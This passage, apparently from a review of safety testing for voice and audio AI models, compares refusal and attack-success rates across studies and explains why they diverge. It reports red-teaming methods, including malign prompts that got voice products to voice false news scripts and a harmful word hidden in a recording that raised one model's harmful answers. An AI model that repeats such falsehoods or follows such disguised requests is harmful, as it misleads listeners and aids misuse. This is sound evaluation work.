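For the most severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not reach the danger levels in the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind reasons that a less capable model is unlikely to reach them either. That argument applies to dangerous abilities but not to refusals, since a less capable model can easily be more willing to answer harmful requests.

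Two later model cards from Google DeepMind cover translation and transcription models. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), from June, describes only the translation model. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), from August, adds two transcription models. Neither card contains safety rates or changes from a predecessor. Refusal rates would mean something different for these models, because a translator or transcriber has to reproduce what people say, even if it is unpleasant.

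Amazon sells Nova 2.0 Sonic to developers and offers Alexa+ to consumers. Savoldi and colleagues record that Amazon describes safety measures and tests for Nova 2.0 Sonic, but they list no languages or input type for those tests. Some of the evidence on Alexa+ comes from an outside test of the finished product.

### False news claims put to three voice products

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ in February 2026 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news claims. The test used 20 false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. Each product received three prompts per claim, for a total of 60. An innocent prompt asked whether the claim was true, a leading prompt assumed it was true and asked for details, and a malign prompt asked for a script presenting it as fact.

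A response failed if it repeated the claim as true, and passed if it corrected the claim or declined to answer. The table combines the published counts with the rates by prompt type from The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*.

| Product | Innocent | Leading | Malign | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 5% | 10% | 50% | 22% (13 of 60) |
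| Gemini Live | 5% | 20% | 45% | 23% (14 of 60) |
| Alexa+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (0 of 60) |

The opening paragraph of NewsGuard's article swaps the malign rates that its table gives for ChatGPT and Gemini. Only the table's version is consistent with the published totals.

ChatGPT and Gemini differ by only one response out of 60, so the test doesn't show which fails less often. Alexa+'s advantage is too large to be chance. It had no failures in 20 malign prompts, but its true failure rate could still be above zero, since the 95% Wilson confidence interval extends to about 16%.

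The other two products each failed on one of the 20 innocent prompts, so an ordinary user who asks either of them whether a story is true would rarely get a false answer. The malign prompts are more relevant to someone who wants audio to share. ChatGPT and Gemini both produced a radio-style report claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims.

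Results also varied by subject. Blachez and colleagues found that Gemini repeated foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 cases and ChatGPT in 5 of 15. Gemini repeated a false health claim once and ChatGPT never did. Google's safety policies for Gemini cover medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus but do not mention political falsehoods, which may partly explain Gemini's results. Corrections of old claims about vaccines are also much easier to find than corrections of a story invented a few weeks earlier.

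This test measures how often a whole product repeats falsehoods, not how often a model refuses dangerous requests. None of the eight categories in the GPT-Live card covers false news, so a model could score well there and still read out an invented news report. Alexa+'s perfect result on this test doesn't show whether it would refuse to help with a crime. OpenAI had known about the problem of repeated falsehoods since at least 2024, when testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists this among risks for which safeguards were at an early stage or still in development.

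Testing the finished product also leaves the cause of a result unclear. When Blachez and colleagues asked Amazon about Alexa+'s result, a vice-president, Leila Rouhi, cited guardrails throughout the service and partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. NewsGuard concludes that access to accurate news can prevent a voice product from spreading falsehoods. That is plausible, but the test didn't compare Alexa+ with and without its news sources.

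Alexa+ might also decline to produce news scripts in general, which would let it pass all the malign prompts. NewsGuard could check this by asking for scripts about true stories on the same subjects.

The results are also specific to the date of the test. ChatGPT Voice still used Advanced Voice Mode in February 2026, five months before GPT-Live replaced it. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating one of its tests weeks or months later will probably give different results, because developers change their models and guardrails and new corrections of a false claim appear online. A user's location, subscription and earlier conversations can also affect the answers.

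## Why studies give the same model different scores

Published refusal rates for Qwen2-Audio on harmful speech range from under 50% to almost 100%. Because the model's weights are fixed, this spread must come from differences in the tests and settings.

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest refusal rate. It tested eight end-to-end models and two cascades on 520 AdvBench requests spoken in a synthetic voice. Qwen2-Audio refused 96.7% of the spoken requests and the same percentage when they were typed.

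The table compares this with other results for Qwen2-Audio and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model with equally puzzling scores.

| Model | Study | Result | Requests | Input | Voice | Judge | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Yang and colleagues | harmful answers in 28.1% of tries, to 56.7% of questions | 350 from FigStep | speech, typed request for steps | synthetic | Llama Guard 3 | 5 |
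| Qwen2-Audio | Djanibekov and colleagues | 0% attack success | 246 from AdvBench | speech | synthetic | set phrases | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | Chen and colleagues | 96.7% refused | 520 from AdvBench | speech only | synthetic | set phrases | 1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | *AHELM* | 46.7% refused | 2024 ChatGPT set, probably 180 items | speech, typed instruction to reply | synthetic | language model | 1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Savoldi and colleagues | 10% unsafe, 13% controversial, 3% safe by accident | dangerous requests and stereotypes | speech with typed question, or typed request with silence or noise | human | GPT-5.5 | 1 |
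| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yang and colleagues | harmful answers in 0.4% of tries, to 1.8% of questions | 350 from FigStep | speech, typed request for steps | synthetic | Llama Guard 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 | *AHELM* | 51.1% refused | 2024 ChatGPT set, probably 180 items | speech, typed instruction to reply | synthetic | language model | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | *AHELM* | 26.1% refused | 2024 ChatGPT set, probably 180 items | speech, typed instruction to reply | synthetic | language model | 1 |

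### Tries, harmful answers and refusals

Much of the spread in Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers comes from whether testers add a typed request for steps and whether they count results by question or by attempt. In the test by Yang and colleagues, with the same questions, voice and judge, the rate was 56.7% by question with the typed request and 10.1% by attempt without it.

The 10.1% is close to the results of other studies: 7.3% for plain speech in *JALMBench*, 10% unsafe responses in RedVox, and 11.4% in the test by Aloufi and colleagues. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since the studies used different questions and judges.

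Repeated tries matter only if the answers can vary, as they could when Yang and colleagues ran the open-weight models at a temperature of 1. If every question had had the same 28.1% chance of failure on each independent try, 81% of questions would have failed at least once in five tries. The actual figure was 56.7%, so some questions were much more likely to fail than others. *AHELM* used a temperature of 0, so extra tries would add little there.

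Qwen2-Audio had a low refusal rate in *AHELM*, but many of its other answers may have been harmless. Aloufi and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with a warning, and plainly harmful answers. In their test, Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% of the requests it understood, almost the same share as in *AHELM*, and answered another 41.9% harmlessly. Only 11.4% of its responses were risky or harmful.

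The same may be true of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but less so if the *AHELM* items include spoken jailbreaks. A jailbreak from Yang and colleagues succeeded against this model in 43.2% of tries. *AHELM* publishes every prompt and response on its website, so rating the non-refusals with Llama Guard 3 could settle the question.

### The choice of questions

A model's scores can vary widely with the topic of the requests. Aloufi and colleagues kept the voice and judge the same while testing 100 requests in each of 14 categories. Qwen2-Audio refused 71.0% of the requests it understood about violating privacy, but only 26.5% of those about animal abuse. Its rate of risky or harmful answers ranged from 4.6% for controversial topics to 21.3% for drug abuse.

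The topic can also change which model appears more cautious. Phi-4-Multimodal refused more of the privacy requests than Qwen2-Audio (84.8%) but far fewer of those on controversial topics (10.1%, compared with 31.0%). It gave a risky or harmful answer to only 1.1% of the requests on controversial topics, despite refusing so few.

AdvBench requests are blunt, which helps explain why Qwen2-Audio refused 96.7% of them. When a model refuses nearly everything, a small difference between speech and text is hard to detect. Chen and colleagues found no difference for Qwen2-Audio, whereas Aloufi and colleagues report that its safety was about 31% worse, in relative terms, in speech than in text. A large drop in refusals can still be detected with blunt requests. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of the AdvBench requests when they were typed and 11.3% when they were spoken.

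### The recording and the voice

A request can be spoken in full or split between speech and text, so two studies can use the same question and get different results because they put the harmful part in different places. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a split in their jailbreak experiment, using 50 questions with one harmful word each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers in 10.5% of tries when that word was disguised in the text and in 43.2% when it was disguised the same way in the recording.

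The effect of the voice is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that models ranked similarly when tested with other speech synthesisers. None of the studies in the table gave Qwen2-Audio the same harmful requests in both human and synthetic voices, so they can't show how much of the spread in its scores is due to the voice.

The choice of human speakers may affect some models' scores. Savoldi and colleagues found a significant difference between men and women in two of eight models. GPT-Realtime-2 gave worse responses to men, and Phi-4-Multimodal gave worse responses to women. Both effects were small, but a test that used mostly men would slightly favour Phi-4-Multimodal.

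### Cut-off answers, instructions and filters

Short response limits tend to raise refusal rates and lower attack success rates, especially for wordy models. Some models open with a warning and give the harmful details later. RedVox instructed its judge not to count such a response as a refusal, but if the answer is cut off after the warning, a judge may still mistake it for one. *AHELM* limited responses to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It used the same limit for all models, so the limit alone can't explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 refused less than 001.

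System instructions and filters also differ between studies. Feng and colleagues tested a protective instruction that nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests. Yang and colleagues measured 0.4% for Gemini with Google's filter and 28.1% for Qwen2-Audio without a filter. Hughes and colleagues turned off the optional part of Google's filter, so two studies of "Gemini 1.5 Pro" can test different protection. A finished app may add further checks.

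Filters also complicate scoring because a blocked request may return nothing. Researchers who count harmful answers score an empty response as safe, but those who count refusals have to decide whether it is a refusal or a technical error.

### Requests that a model misheard

Aloufi and colleagues correct for responses that are safe by accident by leaving out every request that the model misunderstood. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the response to request $i$ shows that the model understood it, and 0 otherwise. Let $E_i$ be 1 if the response is harmful, including a risky answer with a warning, and 0 otherwise. Then

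$$\text{comprehension-aware attack success rate}=\frac{\sum_i C_iE_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

The correction can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two hypothetical models each receive 100 harmful requests and respond harmlessly to every request they misunderstand.

| Invented model | Requests understood | Harmful answers | Attack success rate | Comprehension-aware rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 15 | 15% | 25% |
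| Model 2 | 95 | 19 | 19% | 20% |

Model 1 looks safer before the correction and less safe after it.

The correction was smaller in the actual results. The percentages that Aloufi and colleagues report for each category are consistent with Phi-4-Multimodal understanding 1,340 of 1,400 requests and Qwen2-Audio understanding 1,269. If none of the misunderstood requests drew a harmful answer, the uncorrected attack success rates were about 9.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 10.4% for Qwen2-Audio. The corrected averages are 9.9% and 11.4%, so the order stays the same but the gap grows from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

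The correction depends on being able to tell from the response that the model misunderstood. The judge was told to count a refusal as a sign of understanding, but a model can give a stock apology without understanding anything, as gpt-audio may have done in the test by Stewart and colleagues. Asking the model separately what the user intended, as Han and colleagues did, is a better check.

The corrected rate also assumes that a model would refuse misunderstood requests as often as the others if it understood them. Those requests may be longer or more ambiguous, so the model might refuse more or fewer of them. The uncorrected rate is still the relevant measure of how often a product gives harmful answers today.

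### Judges

Searching for set phrases takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can produce results that seem contradictory. Chen and colleagues found phrases of refusal in 11.3% of LLaMA-Omni's responses to spoken AdvBench requests. Djanibekov and colleagues also searched for phrases and used clean AdvBench speech, but reported a 0% attack success rate for the same model. One possible reason is that Djanibekov and colleagues looked for phrases of agreement too. A model that goes straight to the instructions, or says something irrelevant, may use neither kind of phrase. Chen and colleagues would count such a response as a failure to refuse, but Djanibekov and colleagues may not count it as a successful attack.

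Changing the judge can also change how models rank. *Audio Jailbreak* scored seven models with two judges that defined a successful attack differently. A phrase search counted any response without a refusal phrase, while GPT-4o counted responses that it judged to violate OpenAI's policy. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest attack success rate under the phrase search but the sixth-lowest under GPT-4o. If the lower of SALMONN's two published phrase-search rates is correct, SALMONN had the lowest rate under the phrase search, and GPT-4o Audio had the lowest under GPT-4o.

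Language models usually judge responses better than phrase lists do, but they disagree with people and with one another. Savoldi and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Qwen3Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Alibaba, on their 250 hand-labelled responses. The table gives the agreement between two people and each judge's F1 score against the final human labels. The two measures aren't directly comparable.

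| Verdict | Agreement between people | GPT-5.5, F1 | Qwen3Guard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the request | 0.95 | 0.94 | – |
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Safe, or controversial/unsafe | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Safe, controversial or unsafe | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Qwen3Guard does not check whether a response is related to the request, so it could not have identified responses that were safe by accident. Its performance was fairly close to GPT-5.5's when responses were sorted into two classes of harm, but much worse with three. A study that used it to count "unsafe" responses separately from "controversial" ones would probably get noticeably different rates for the same answers.

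Even GPT-5.5 was a less reliable judge outside English, with a three-class F1 score of 0.89 in English and between 0.73 and 0.79 in the other four languages. Its errors could therefore account for some of the difference that RedVox found between English and other languages, although these scores don't show the direction of those errors.

A judge may also have its own guardrails. OpenAI's moderation system flagged about 300 of more than 62,000 items (0.5%), so GPT-5.5 never judged them. Savoldi and colleagues checked 50 of these responses, found all of them safe, and counted the whole set as safe refusals. The flagged items were few and spread evenly across models, so they can't have changed the results much. A test with more explicit requests might lose a larger share of its items.

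Aloufi and colleagues found a similar weakness in their judge, an open-weight safety model from OpenAI. On 50 responses from the safety test, the judge's labels matched a human expert's in 96% of cases for comprehension, but in only 68% for safety, which had four possible labels. The expert was a co-author of the paper but did not see the judge's labels. Given this disagreement, the difference of 1.5 percentage points between Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio is weak evidence that either is safer.

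*AHELM* compared five language models as judges of how well answers matched a reference text. Their agreement with people ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.51 to 0.84. The paper left for future work how the choice of judge affects the model rankings.

### Comparisons that hold

Two scores are comparable when the requests, recordings, judge and settings are the same. For commercial models, the tests should also take place at about the same time. These conditions are easiest to meet within a single study.

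Chen and colleagues compared LLaMA-Omni, which has a Llama 3.1 backbone and Whisper's speech encoder, with several systems, and one of their cascades joined Whisper to the same Llama model. The cascade refused 98.1% of the spoken AdvBench requests and LLaMA-Omni refused 11.3%. The phrase search may have missed some refusals, but that could hardly explain the 87-point gap. LLaMA-Omni lost most of its backbone's refusals when the requests were spoken, while Qwen2-Audio refused spoken and written requests equally often in the same test.

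Smaller differences need closer analysis. Suppose an old and a new version of a model receive the same 200 harmful requests. The old version refuses 160 (80%) and the new one refuses 172 (86%). Their responses compare as follows.

| | New version refuses | New version does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 156 | 4 |
| Old version does not refuse | 16 | 24 |

Treating these as two separate rates gives a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −1.3 to +13.3 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. But this calculation allows for one version having happened to receive easier requests, which is impossible here because both received the same ones.

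A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses this information. Both versions responded the same way to 180 requests, so the test compares them only on the other 20, which split 16 to 4. If the versions were equally likely to refuse, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The confidence interval narrows to about +1.7 to +10.3 points.

The variance of the difference between two refusal rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ on $n$ requests shows why:

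$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2-\hat p_1)=\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)-2c}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is the covariance between the two versions' refusals. It is positive when both tend to refuse the same requests, as successive versions of a model usually do, and a positive $c$ makes the estimated difference between them more precise. With separate sets of requests, $c$ is zero, and each version in this example would need about 580 requests to match the precision of 200 shared ones. Testing both versions on the same requests brings no gain in precision if their refusals are unrelated.

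*AHELM* used two tests to check whether models transcribe men and women equally well. The paired test compared men and women reading the same sentences, while the unpaired test compared separate groups of men and women, who may have read different sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was significant only in the paired test (p = 0.02). For Qwen2-Audio, it was significant only in the unpaired test (p = 0.03), so it could be due to the sentences instead of the voices.
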